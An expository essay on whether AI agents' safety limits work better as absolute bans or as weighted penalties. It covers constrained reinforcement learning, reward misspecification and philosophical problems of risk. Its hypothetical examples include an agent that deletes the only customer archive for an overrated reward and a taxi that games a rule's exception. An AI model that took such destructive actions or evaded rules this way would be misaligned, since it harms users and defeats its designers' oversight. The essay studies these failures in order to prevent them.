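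Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priority suits only objectives that people are unwilling to trade off, and that such objectives may be uncommon in practice. They concede that an ordinary single-number reward may be enough when the designer knows the environment and it doesn't change. In such cases a finite penalty can have the same effect as a ban, but the size needed depends on the gains and risks the agent will face.

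### When the violation is certain

Let *G* be the most task reward an agent could ever gain by choosing a violation over its best safe plan, and let *M* be the penalty for a violation. If the agent knows for certain which plans cause violations, any *M* above *G* keeps it from choosing those plans. The shortcut earns 2 points more than the detour, so a penalty above 2 protects the vase when the detour is open. If the robot's only alternative is to stay put, the penalty has to exceed 8, so a penalty of 9 covers both cases.

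If *G* has no upper limit, no finite penalty is enough. This is why Armstrong and Levinstein bound the task utility *u*. They also require that the AI can get close to the bound without much difficulty, which keeps the required penalty small. For example, if *u* runs from 0 to 1, a violation can gain at most 0.05 when a safe plan scores 0.95, but up to 0.9 when the best safe plan scores only 0.1. An upper bound alone would not limit *G* if safe plans could score arbitrarily badly.

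Balogh proves a general version for a fixed penalty on forbidden actions. If every action's value to the agent lies between −*B* and *B*, the penalty keeps the agent to permitted actions in every case if and only if it is larger than 2*B*. The worst case is a choice between a permitted action worth −*B* and a forbidden one worth *B*, where a penalty of exactly 2*B* produces a tie. If values have no bound, no finite penalty is large enough for every case.

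In the water world, serving someone earns the agent 3 points of thanks, while its own task earns a reward that Balogh can raise. With a penalty of 10, the agent prefers to do harm once the reward for its own task exceeds 13. A penalty of 1,000 raises that threshold to 1,003. Multiplying the value of a harmful action by a small factor fails in a similar way. With a factor of 0.01, the agent chooses harm if a one-off reward exceeds 3,391.

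Balogh also shows that a ban on actions doesn't require an infinite penalty. The function

σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*))

turns any value *t* into a number between 0 and 1, and a larger *t* always gives a larger result. If forbidden actions score σ(*t*) and permitted actions score 1 + σ(*t*), every permitted action scores above 1 and every forbidden one below 1. The agent's order of preference among permitted actions stays the same. The method works because it squeezes all task values into a bounded range before adding the bonus for being permitted.

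This bans actions that the designer has already classified as forbidden. If the designer instead applied the same scores to outcomes and let the agent average them, each outcome would have a single finite score, so continuity would hold. The agent would again accept a small chance of a forbidden outcome in exchange for a better permitted one.

### When the violation is only a risk

Suppose an action is certain to earn *G* more than the safe alternative but has a probability *p* of causing a violation. With a penalty of *M*, its expected advantage is *G* − *pM*. The agent takes the action when

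*p* < *G*/*M*.

The right side is the break-even probability, the gain divided by the penalty. The penalty of 9 protected the vase from certain breakage, but it would let the robot accept up to a 22% risk of breaking the vase for 2 extra points. With a penalty of 1,000, the robot would accept a risk of up to one in 500, and with a penalty of one million, up to one in 500,000.

Small risks add up over many decisions. Squeezing past the papers earns 1 point more than the detour and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of knocking over the vase. A robot with a penalty of 900 for breaking the vase therefore squeezes past on every delivery. If someone replaces the vase each time it breaks and the risks are independent, the chance that the robot breaks at least one vase in a thousand deliveries is about 63%.

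Besanson uses a two-state example to argue that penalties can't replace hard constraints. In the first state, the agent chooses between a safe action, which earns 0, and a risky one. With probability 1 − ε, the risky action earns *G* and the agent stays where it is. With probability ε, it causes a violation, costs *M* and sends the agent to a final state. Over one step, the risky action has an expected reward of

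(1 − ε)*G* − ε*M*.

This is positive when *G* > ε(*G* + *M*), which means ε < *G*/(*G* + *M*). The break-even probability is slightly lower than *G*/*M* because the agent also forfeits the gain when a violation occurs. If *G* is 1 and *M* is 999, the agent takes the risk whenever ε is below one in a thousand. For any finite *M*, a small enough ε makes the risky action the better choice. A cap of zero on expected violations rules out the risky action for any *G*.

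Besanson fixes the penalty before choosing the probability, so the example proves that no single penalty works in every environment. It doesn't describe an environment in which every penalty fails, although his formal claim could be read that way. If ε is known and above zero, the designer can make the safe action best by setting *M* above *G*(1 − ε)/ε. Besanson says that some reward functions can represent a constraint, but raises the practical objection that very large penalties make the reward signal numerically difficult to learn from.

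Zimmer and colleagues similarly prove that no constant weight reproduces their worst-case constraint for every possible reward and cost. Their training method replaces the reward with a fixed penalty once the model breaks the constraint. Their guarantee that the constraint holds almost surely applies in the limit as that penalty grows without bound.

In a given environment, a finite penalty is equivalent to a zero-risk ban if it exceeds the ratio of gain to risk for every risky plan. This ratio is 1/0.001 = 1,000 for the squeeze and 2/1 = 2 for the shortcut, so any penalty above 1,000 makes the robot take the detour, as a ban would. A finite list of plans with a safe alternative always has a highest ratio, so a single-number reward can be enough in a known, fixed environment. The designer still has to know the smallest risks well enough to calculate that ratio.

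When the agent can choose from a continuous range of risks, the ratio of gain to risk may have no maximum. Suppose the robot can choose how close to pass to the vase, and accepting a risk *p* of breaking it gains 2*p* points. Any penalty above 2 then keeps the risk at zero. But if the gain is 2√*p* points, the ratio is 2/√*p*, which grows without limit as *p* shrinks. With a penalty of *M*, the robot maximises 2√*p* − *Mp* by choosing *p* = 1/*M*². It accepts a risk of one in a million when the penalty is 1,000, and no finite penalty brings the risk to zero.

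### The weight implied by a budget

A cap on expected cost also implies a penalty weight, called the Lagrange multiplier. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) studies when solving for that weight also solves the capped problem.

Take the robot's average impact budget of 4, and go back to the original impacts of 1, 4 and 5 for the detour, squeeze and shortcut. For a chosen weight λ, find the highest value of

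*u* + λ(4 − R)

over all plans. Any policy that keeps to the budget has an average R of at most 4, so the added term can't lower its score. The highest value is therefore an upper bound on the average reward the robot can earn within the budget. At λ = 1 the bound is 9, at λ = 0.25 it is 7.75, and at λ = 0.5 it is 7.5. No other weight gives a bound below 7.5.

The robot's mix of three shortcuts to one detour earns exactly 7.5, so the lowest bound is also the best achievable result. The weight that gives this bound, 0.5, is the Lagrange multiplier. It is also the rate at which the best result improves as the budget is relaxed, so raising the average budget from 4 to 4.1 would let the robot earn 0.05 more.

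The difference between the lowest bound and the best achievable result is called the duality gap. If the robot had to use one plan for all deliveries, its best option within the budget would be the squeeze, which earns 7 and leaves a gap of 0.5, but randomising between plans closes that gap. Paternain and colleagues prove that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap if rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). Their proof relies on the fact that, for any two policies and any weighted average of their expected totals, some policy achieves that average. They conclude that weights and limits trace out the same Pareto front, although the relation between a particular weight and its corresponding limit isn't simple.

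An agent trained with the right weight may still break the limit. At λ = 0.5, the detour and the shortcut score the same, so a robot that always takes the shortcut is also optimal. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem with an agent that monitors two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them, where it can't stay for two steps in a row.

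Suppose time in the middle earns 1 point per step and both regions have the same weight. If the weight is above 1, the agent does best by staying in one region forever. If it is below 1, the agent returns to the middle every other step, so it spends only half its time in the two regions combined, when it needs to spend two thirds. If the weight is 1, every policy ties, including those that never visit one of the regions. Unequal weights do no better, because the agent favours one region and neglects the other.

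Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep adjusting the weights while the agent is running. Each weight rises when the agent falls short of a requirement and drops when the agent exceeds it. They prove that the agent then meets the requirements in the long run with probability one, and that making the adjustments smaller can bring its average reward as close to the best possible as the designer likes.

For the delivery robot, each shortcut exceeds the budget of 4 by 1 unit and raises the weight by one small step. Each detour is 3 units under budget and lowers the weight by three of those steps. The weight stays near 0.5, and the robot takes three shortcuts for every detour. It meets its budget almost exactly on average, but it breaks a vase on three deliveries in four.

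A limit on expected violations works as a ban only when the limit is zero. Costs can't be negative, so no policy can get below that limit. Slater's condition therefore fails, and the result of Paternain and colleagues no longer guarantees that a finite weight is enough. Many training methods raise the weight, or multiplier, while costs are above the limit and lower it while they are below. Belouadah and colleagues note that the multiplier tends to lag behind the agent's behavior, which makes the agent unsafe while the multiplier is too small and overcautious once it has grown too large. When the limit is zero, costs can never fall below it, so these methods never lower the multiplier.

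### A hard constraint made from a large weight

This happened in a study of heating control. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and no cooling. The controller had to keep the temperature within comfort bounds while using as little electricity as possible. The soft version minimised energy use plus a weighted penalty for leaving the bounds, and was tested with twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. The hard version was supposed to allow no violations.

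They tested both versions with model predictive control and with two reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG. Model predictive control uses a model of the house to plan 24 hours ahead and replans every 15 minutes. A simulated run could start outside the comfort bounds, so no controller could satisfy the hard version at every step. The researchers therefore used large weights for the hard version too. They set the weight to 1,000 for model predictive control. For the learning algorithms, they used a multiplier that training could raise to at most 100, and it reached 100 in every run.

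The table compares the hard version with the soft version at its largest weight, 2. A violation of one kelvin-hour is equivalent to the temperature being one degree outside the bounds for one hour.

| Method | Energy, soft (kWh/m²) | Energy, hard (kWh/m²) | Extra energy | Violation, soft (kelvin-hours) | Violation, hard (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 2.16 | 2.30 | 6.8% | 6.5 | 4.3 |
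| SAC | 2.11 | 2.81 | 33% | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | 2.13 | 2.76 | 30% | 14.3 | 12.7 |

In model predictive control, the large weight can reasonably be called a hard constraint. The penalty grows in proportion to the violation, and above a certain weight it becomes an *exact penalty*. The controller's plan is then identical to the plan under a true constraint whenever its model predicts that the constraint can be satisfied. When it can't be, larger weights bring the plan closer to the one with the smallest violation, which strict priority would choose. Raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 changed energy use by only 0.7%.

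A penalty proportional to the size of a violation can deter even the smallest one. Suppose a violation of size *x* saves *x* points of energy. A penalty of 1,000*x* removes the violation completely. If the penalty is 1,000*x*² instead, it is smaller than the energy saved whenever *x* is below 1/1,000, so the controller still chooses a violation of 1/2,000.

The learning algorithms have no comparable justification. Liebeskind and colleagues acknowledge that the 30–33% increase in energy use depends on stopping the multiplier at 100. They also trained weighted versions of SAC and DDPG at a fixed weight of 100. The weighted versions had violations of 3.8 and 5.2 kelvin-hours, compared with 7.5 and 12.7 for the versions with the "hard" constraint. The weighted SAC used more energy than its constrained counterpart, at 3.10 kWh/m², while the two DDPG versions used similar amounts.

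Avoiding the last violations took far more energy per kelvin-hour than avoiding the earlier ones. At weights between 0.05 and 0.4, each kelvin-hour avoided took at most 0.003 kWh/m². Going from a weight of 2 to the hard version took 0.069 kWh/m² per kelvin-hour avoided for model predictive control and 0.39 kWh/m² for DDPG.

The study covers one simulated house with perfect weather forecasts, and a cold room can be warmed again, so these figures don't indicate how much performance an agent would lose under a ban on irreversible actions. They do show that a designer who knows only that a constraint is called hard can predict little about how the agent will behave. For the two learning algorithms, the designer would also need to know that the multiplier stopped at 100.

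## The case for an absolute ban

The arguments for a ban mostly concern situations where designers don't know the gains and risks an agent will face. When they do know, a finite penalty can have the same effect as a ban. The arguments apply whether the ban is a list of forbidden actions, a zero-risk requirement or strict priority for safety, because each stops the agent from accepting an avoidable violation in return for more task reward.

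### When the reward overrates a harmful plan

The reward that designers write down is a proxy for what they want. The argument from errors in this proxy has three premises:

1. The proxy reward gives some plans too many points, and its errors are probably largest for extreme plans that the designers never considered.
2. The agent searches for the plan with the highest score, so it tends to find plans that the reward overrates.
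3. A weighted penalty lets mistaken points offset damage just as well as deserved ones.

An agent with a weighted penalty may therefore do serious damage for a benefit that doesn't exist, whereas a ban applies regardless of the size of the reward.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to free up disk space and rewards it with 1 point per gigabyte. The company needs only 200 gigabytes, and any further space is worthless to it. The agent can delete temporary files, which has an impact of 1, or the only copy of the customer archive, which has an impact of 100. The penalty weight λ is 10.

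| Plan | Space freed (GB) | Penalty | Score with the proxy reward | Score if reward stopped at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 200 | 10 | 190 | 190 |
| Delete the archive | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | −800 |

The agent deletes the archive. The designers had reason to think the weight was safe, since the penalty of 1,000 points is five times the most the company could gain. If the reward had stopped at 200 points, any positive weight would have saved the archive. With the faulty reward, the weight has to be above about 48.5 to save it. A ban on deleting the only copy of a file would have saved the archive even if no one had noticed the error.

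A similar problem can arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model trained on people's judgments scores a language model's outputs. Developers usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the language model has moved from its original behavior. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors are relatively common, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. Developers can make the best policies as useful as they want by loosening the penalty if the errors are light-tailed, meaning that large errors quickly become rare.

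The penalty may be small because the model only has to change its behavior slightly. Suppose the original model produces a worthless output one time in a million, and the reward model overrates it by a million points. Making that output a thousand times more likely raises the average reward by about 1,000 points but adds only about 0.006 to the KL divergence. A hard cap on the divergence would probably not stop this, so a ban would have to cover the output itself. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed errors, but warn that future rewards might not be.

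The main reply is that a ban also depends on a specification, the list of what is forbidden. *ROSARL* (2023) argues that specifying a separate cost can be as hard as specifying a reward, and that designers should improve the reward instead. In its method, the agent uses its current value estimates to set the penalty for unsafe states. That penalty would presumably grow if the archive's reward were too high, but someone would still have to mark deleting the archive as unsafe.

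Designers can also leave loopholes in a ban. An agent that may not delete the archive could free almost as much space by overwriting it with an empty file. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a related problem, norm avoidance, in which an agent follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. For example, a tram that may speed only when it is late might make itself late by waiting at a stop to collect more passengers, then speed to the next one.

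This happened in one of his experiments, where he trained a simulated taxi to minimise rule violations first and maximise reward second. The taxi was not allowed to drive fast unless it was carrying a passenger in the evening, when it counted as late. It learned to wait for evening instead of going straight to its passenger, and the system recorded no violation.

Alcaraz doubts that more careful drafting is enough, because conceptual flaws have often gone unnoticed in computing. He proposes that the agent track whether it caused an exception itself. The most elaborate version behaved as he wanted in all six of his small test cases, while a plain reward maximiser did so in only one. But that version also requires designers to specify which states count as reaching a goal.

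An absolute ban does not cover harms that its definition omits, but a weighted penalty likewise ignores damage that its impact measure misses. A ban at least applies no matter how large the reward for the forbidden action. The case for a ban therefore seems strongest for harms that designers can describe precisely in advance, such as losing the last copy of a file.

### Mistakes with unequal costs

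Designers will sometimes make an agent too cautious and sometimes not cautious enough. If it does too little, they can see that the work is unfinished and relax the rules, but changing the rules won't bring back something irreplaceable that the agent has destroyed. Supporters of a ban conclude that designers should forbid irreversible changes, at least until they know more.

Training can involve a similar imbalance. According to *ROSARL*, penalties that are too small lead to unsafe behavior, while overly large ones may slow learning. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that too much penalty can stop an agent from exploring enough. An agent that explores too little may never learn its task, but its developers can lower the penalty and train it again.

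However, this asymmetry only supports a large penalty, not an absolute ban. Suppose a cleaning robot finds an unlabelled box of papers. It loses 10 points if it keeps the box until the owner returns. If it throws the box away, it loses 10,000 points if the papers turn out to matter and nothing otherwise. The robot should keep the box if the chance that the papers matter is above one in a thousand. If the chance is one in a million, throwing the box away has an expected penalty of only 0.01 points. The chance to learn more before deciding also has value, but that value is finite too.

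Justifying an infinite penalty requires further premises. One possible premise is that no amount of task reward could make up for the loss. The Safety First axiom of Shakerinava and colleagues expresses this view of a critical failure. The premise may be plausible for human extinction, but it is much less plausible for the loss of a box of papers.

A ban can also make sense when the loss is finite, if the agent can't estimate the risks reliably. If the robot's one-in-a-million estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 10,000, a simple rule against throwing away unidentified papers may work better than a calculation. This argument for a ban would weaken if the robot's estimates improved.

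Both routes also assume that a safe alternative exists. The robot can leave the box where it is, but a robot that fails to deliver medicine in time may let a patient die. Nobody can correct that mistake either, so doing too little is no longer easier to correct than doing too much.

Designers who accept these premises could still use a very large finite penalty, but such penalties are hard to train with. Belouadah and colleagues add that they can make the agent too conservative, which is a reason to enforce the limit separately from the reward.

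### Small losses that add up

Under a weighted penalty, an agent may accept many tasks that each look worthwhile but together do more damage than anyone would have approved. Suppose the agent judges each task *t* separately and accepts its impact *r*ₜ whenever the gain exceeds λ*r*ₜ, where λ is the penalty weight. If it accepts all *n* tasks, the total impact is *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ, and the test doesn't limit this sum. If the changes are irreversible, the damage also can't be repaired between tasks.

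Suppose a robot repeatedly surveys a wood containing 1,000 old oaks. On each survey, cutting down one oak saves time worth 3 points and has an impact of 1. With a penalty weight of 2, the robot loses 2 points for each oak but still gains 1 overall, so it cuts one down every time. After 1,000 surveys, it has earned 3,000 points, lost 2,000 to penalties and cut down every oak.

A lifetime budget of 50 trees would stop the robot from cutting down any more than that. If it could predict its future surveys, it could save the budget for those where cutting down a tree helps most. Otherwise, it might use up the budget on the first 50 surveys.

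Defenders of a price can reply that if every oak is equally valuable and 2 points is the right price, the robot has made 1,000 good trades. The result seems wrong because losing the last oaks is worse than losing the first few. The designer can include this in the price. Suppose losing *k* trees does a total of *k*²/100 points of harm. The *k*th tree should then cost

(2*k* − 1)/100

points, which is 0.01 for the first tree and 19.99 for the last. The robot stops after 150 trees, because the next one would cost 3.01 points and gain only 3. If the robot instead pays 2 points for every tree, it does 10,000 points of harm to gain 3,000.

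| Rule | Trees lost after 10 surveys | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Rising price | 10 | 100 | 150 |
| Lifetime budget of 50 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Ban on cutting down oaks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rising penalty and the budget both require a record that persists from one survey to the next. All the robots in the wood also have to share it. Otherwise, twenty robots with separate budgets of 50 could cut down every tree.

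A robot can follow a ban on cutting down any oak by checking each action separately. To follow a ban on destroying the wood, it also needs a record of the trees it has already cut. No single cut destroys the wood, so without that record the robot might never find an action that breaks the rule. People can replace one lost tree, so in this case the argument supports a limit on the total number cut, which may be well above zero.

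Discounting can also understate accumulated harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 100 steps ahead counts only about 0.37 times as much as one now. Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations in tasks of limited length, so that distant but unavoidable violations count in full. He also suggests that designers could give rules different weights, so that many minor violations can outweigh one serious one.

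He offers a more lenient version of his agent that accepts expected violations up to a small margin above the minimum. With a margin of 0.3, it would choose an action with 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15 over one with no expected violations and a reward of 10. The agent applies the margin separately to each choice, so the extra violations could add up over a long task.

### Checking a rule without knowing the reward

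An absolute ban should be easier to check and explain than a weighted penalty. Users, inspectors and courts may need to know whether an agent will take a particular action. Under a ban, they only need to know whether the rule covers that action, whereas under a penalty the answer depends on the weight, the task reward and the other plans available.

Testing a penalty weight in one setting may be a poor guide to how it works in another. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) reports that a coefficient that produces satisfactory behavior in one domain may cause catastrophic failure in another. Its experiments concern reinforcement learning in general, but an inspector testing an impact penalty would face the same problem.

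Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, keeps violations out of the reward. After each action, a component called the judge determines which rules apply and reports any violations. The agent learns separate estimates of future reward and future violations. When choosing an action, it gives strict priority to avoiding violations over gaining reward.

In one worked example, a taxi is near a waiting customer. The rules forbid stopping on the road, but the taxi company's model of the rules supports an exception for taxis. The police's model cancels that exception because there is a parking space nearby.

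| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

Under an absolute ban, the taxi drives at 50 km/h, and an inspector can explain why it didn't stop by looking only at the column of violations. If the designers had instead subtracted a penalty for each violation from the reward, the taxi would have stopped on the road for any penalty below 40 points. The inspector would need to know the rewards for stopping and for the best legal alternative to work out that threshold.

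Alcaraz treats following norms as an obligation that the agent should not weigh against its task. AJAR, an earlier system he helped develop, combined judges' moral assessments and the task reward into one number. He now considers that unsuitable for norms, partly because an unbounded reward could outweigh any finite penalty. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation also fails, because it would raise a negative reward to zero and add no penalty for further violations.

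In his simplest test, on a 10 × 10 grid, the taxi learned to earn 77 of the 79 points available without committing any violations. This shows that an agent in a small environment can learn to avoid violations while giving up little reward. But he compared only two versions of his own agent, so the results don't show how well a weighted penalty would have worked.

The taxi will still break a rule if every available action leads to a violation. After an accident, investigators could reconnect the models of the taxi company and police to work out which rules applied at the time. An operator can tell the trained agent that a rule applies regardless of its exceptions, if the agent encountered such instructions in training.

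The case for separate scores extends beyond rule-following agents. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) respond to a paper arguing that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. They object to treating reward as a single number and favour models with several explicit objectives. Even if a single number could produce intelligent behaviour, they consider the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour unacceptable in artificial general intelligence. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* similarly describes constraints as a more natural way to quantify safety requirements.

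Separate scores make trade-offs easier to inspect, but they don't require a ban. An agent can report expected reward and expected violations separately, then combine them with a weight or a non-linear formula to choose an action. Vamplew and colleagues' objection to a single number therefore only partly supports absolute limits.

How easy a ban is to check also depends on the facts it refers to. An inspector can measure a taxi's speed, but checking the rule about stopping requires knowing whether the taxi is in service and whether there is parking nearby. A ban on irreversible changes is even harder to check, because the inspector has to judge what anyone could restore later. Alcaraz's agent also acts on learned predictions of violations, which may be wrong, so an inspector who confirmed that it puts avoiding violations first would still need to test whether it predicts them accurately.

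## The case against an absolute ban

Most critics of absolute bans have in mind a ban on all irreversible change. Some of their objections also apply to a narrower ban, such as one on deleting the only copy of a file, even though it covers a single act that designers can describe and an agent rarely needs.

### Every action changes something for good

Every action or inaction has lasting physical effects, which Armstrong and Levinstein call the fundamental challenge of the low-impact approach. A ban on every irreversible change would therefore rule out every option, including doing nothing. To avoid this, designers have to exempt the changes that don't matter. Deciding which changes matter requires a value judgement, and much of the appeal of a general rule was that it avoided such judgements.

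Their long list of assorted variables is one answer, which they call coarse-graining. Two possible worlds count as the same if every variable has the same value in both, once designers have sorted continuous variables, such as air pressure, into ranges. Let *V* be the full list of values, *X* the event that the AI is on, and ¬*X* the event that it never comes on. One measure of impact is then

R = the maximum, over all lists of values *v*, of |P(*V* = *v* | *X*) − P(*V* = *v* | ¬*X*)|.

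This is the most that the AI changes the probability of any list of values.

The variables don't have to be important in themselves. Armstrong and Levinstein want enough of them, and enough variety, that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some. Designers still have to exclude variables that depend directly on whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. They can include a whole county's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

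A strict ban may stop an AI whose share of an effect is too small to distinguish from normal variation, even if a weighted penalty would let it run. Suppose the list records the county's monthly electricity use in ranges one megawatt-hour wide, and the AI uses one kilowatt-hour. The AI can predict which range the total would fall in without it, but not where in that range. Its own use then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of pushing the total into the next range, so R is 0.001 if nothing else on the list changes. With a penalty weight of 10, the AI loses 0.01 points. A ban on any R above zero would prevent it from running at all. To let it run, designers would have to allow some small R, which would turn the ban into an impact budget.

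Naiff and Goel doubt that any natural simplification of the world would pick out the changes that matter. They repeat an example of Armstrong's in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial next to this if impact were measured by the mass displaced. People consider the killing the greater change because of what they value.

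But Naiff and Goel also offer a reply that defenders of a ban can use. People with opposed values may still agree about which changes are large. They suggest that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful, though not about whether it was good. Where people disagree about impact, designers could cautiously count an act as impactful if anyone considers it so.

Under a ban, this cautious rule would give everyone a veto. If one resident regards every felled tree as a grave loss, the agent can't fell any tree, even one about to crush a house. With a weighted penalty, the agent could still fell that tree if the reward were large enough.

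Defenders of a ban can avoid most of the difficulty by banning only changes they name. Their list still reflects a value judgement, but so does the choice of an impact measure for a weighted penalty.

### Almost every action risks a forbidden outcome

Philosophers have debated a similar problem for moral rules that hold whatever the consequences. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask how such a rule applies when nobody knows whether an act would break it. Aboodi and colleagues (2008) describe Jackson and Smith's main example in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*. A skier is about to cause an avalanche, perhaps on purpose, that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. A rule against intentionally killing the innocent doesn't specify how sure the rescuer must be of the skier's guilt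 before shooting.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to any theory in which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. He finds three possible answers:

- *Zero tolerance* forbids any act that has some chance of breaking the rule.
- *Maximal tolerance* absolutely forbids only acts that are certain to break it.
- A *risk threshold* absolutely forbids acts whose chance of breaking it is above some level *t*.

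All three cause trouble for an agent that frees up disk space under a ban on destroying the only copy of a file.

Under zero tolerance, the agent can't delete anything, because there is always some chance that a backup has failed unnoticed. Huemer similarly points out that any act might break a forgotten promise. Strict priority for safety would let the agent act, but the smallest difference in risk would then outweigh any benefit. Suppose one plan frees all the space the company needs, with a two-in-a-billion risk of destroying the only copy of a file, and another frees almost none, with a one-in-a-billion risk. The agent would choose the second plan even if the first were worth a million times more.

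If the ban's tolerance for risk is set to the maximum, it almost never applies. An agent that is 99.9% sure it is about to destroy the only copy of something may go ahead if the reward is large enough.

A threshold seems more sensible. Let *t* be 1%, and suppose the agent can delete two batches of files, each with an independent 0.8% risk of destroying an only copy. If the space is valuable enough, each deletion is permissible on its own. But the risk that at least one of them destroys an only copy is

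1 − 0.992² ≈ 1.6%,

which is above the threshold. The agent may therefore delete the first batch whether or not it deletes the second, and the second whether or not it deletes the first, but may not delete both. After 100 such batches, the risk is about 55%.

Huemer considers this paradoxical. He accepts that two permissible acts can be wrong together if one changes the effect of the other. For instance, cutting either of two wires might defuse a bomb, while cutting both sets it off. But deleting one batch of files doesn't make deleting the other riskier.

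#### Replies to the problem of risk

One reply is to apply the threshold to all of the agent's actions taken together. Huemer objects that, if there were an absolute ban on punishing the innocent, this would abolish criminal justice. Suppose the threshold is 1% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is one in 100,000. Over a million convictions, they would still punish about ten innocent people, and the chance of punishing at least one would be about 99.995%, far above the threshold.

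This reply also requires deciding whose risks to add together. If everyone's risks count, one jury's verdict restricts the next jury. If each jury counts only its own risks, one might need to be 95% sure of guilt, while another needs to be 99% sure because it has already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent. For AI agents, Armstrong and Levinstein raise the related worry that several low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but call this a patch.

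A limit on total risk nevertheless seems more reasonable for an AI agent than for a court system, because a society can't stop holding trials, but a company can usually accept an agent that deletes fewer files.

Another reply is to set a separate threshold for each potential victim. Huemer tests this with a 10% limit. He imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one person who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by having a computer destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, killing a million innocent people. Nobody in the ten cities faces more than a 10% risk, so the rule allows the soldier to destroy a city but not to shoot the one person.

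Some absolutists forbid only intended harm and allow harm that a person foresees but doesn't intend. Huemer argues that the problem of risk still arises when someone intentionally harms a person who might be innocent. A more basic flaw for low-impact agents is that a ban on intended harm would permit most side effects. For example, a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room doesn't intend to break it.

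Another reply is to ignore very small risks. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, considers someone who could drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, with a one-in-10-million chance of killing somebody on the way. If avoiding a death has strict priority over avoiding headaches, the person should stay at home. Smith's method drops every outcome less likely than a threshold, such as one in 5 million, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. It then compares the options in strict order of priority. The possible death falls below the threshold, so the drive becomes permissible.

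Smith builds on Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), which excludes such outcomes from the decision from the start. Lee-Stronach lets the threshold vary with the moral stakes and the time the person has to decide.

However, the result can depend on how someone describes the outcomes. In another of Smith's examples, one pill in a pile of 10 million is poisonous and the others cure headaches. The chance of handing a friend the poisonous pill is below the threshold, but so is the chance of handing over any other particular pill. If the outcomes specify which pill the friend receives, the method drops all of them and leaves nothing to compare. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally, partly because the result depends on how people divide up the possibilities.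 Smith proposes defining negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be, instead of how improbable it is.

Huemer would give up absolute priority. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with some finite weight *W*, a violation with probability *p* should count with weight *pW*. A weighted penalty treats risk this way, which gives the agent a break-even probability of violation for any possible gain. *W* can still be so large that only extreme circumstances outweigh it.

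He accepts that an absolute rule could work if people could be certain whether an act falls under it, but he isn't sure that any widely held moral theory meets this condition. Some rules for software might meet it. If designers remove the delete command from an agent's tools, they can be almost certain that the agent can't use that command. But they can't be certain that it won't lose a file in another way, such as by overwriting it.

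### Many useful tasks require irreversible acts

Some tasks require irreversible acts. A surgeon can't undo the removal of an appendix, a demolition crew can't restore the original building, and the sender of a message can't make the recipient forget it. An agent banned from irreversible acts could do none of these jobs, however valuable they were. Krakovna and colleagues make this point with the example of breaking eggs to make an omelette. They think constraints work well when designers know exactly what an agent must avoid, but are too inflexible as a general rule against side effects.

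An absolute ban could be limited to side effects, which would let the agent break the eggs an omelette recipe calls for. Designers would then have to specify how many eggs the exemption covers. If it covers every egg in the kitchen, the agent might knock over a carton of twelve to finish a second sooner, although it needs only three. If it covers exactly three, the agent can't replace a rotten one and so can't finish the omelette.

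A weighted penalty can allow a useful irreversible action and still deter a wasteful one. Suppose the agent gains 20 points for the omelette and 1 for each second saved, and loses 1 for each broken egg. It breaks a fourth egg to replace a rotten one, but doesn't knock over the carton, since it would lose 9 points to gain 1.

Sending a message is harder to exempt because its effects can spread widely. Armstrong and Levinstein note that people might report and discuss even the fact that an AI had done something, and that this could affect economic policy, philosophy and the development of AI. They worry that an AI with a weighted penalty might then have no safe setting, because it could only do nothing or have a large impact. This difficulty therefore isn't limited to bans. They propose solving it with exemptions from the penalty, and designers could use similar exemptions with a ban.

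The simplest approach is to exempt the content of the AI's message when measuring its impact. If the AI is off, a second device sends a random message, so any message the AI might send could also be sent without it. Designers then compare the world with and without the AI, given the same message. This discourages the AI from affecting the world except through its message, but the message itself can still be dangerous.

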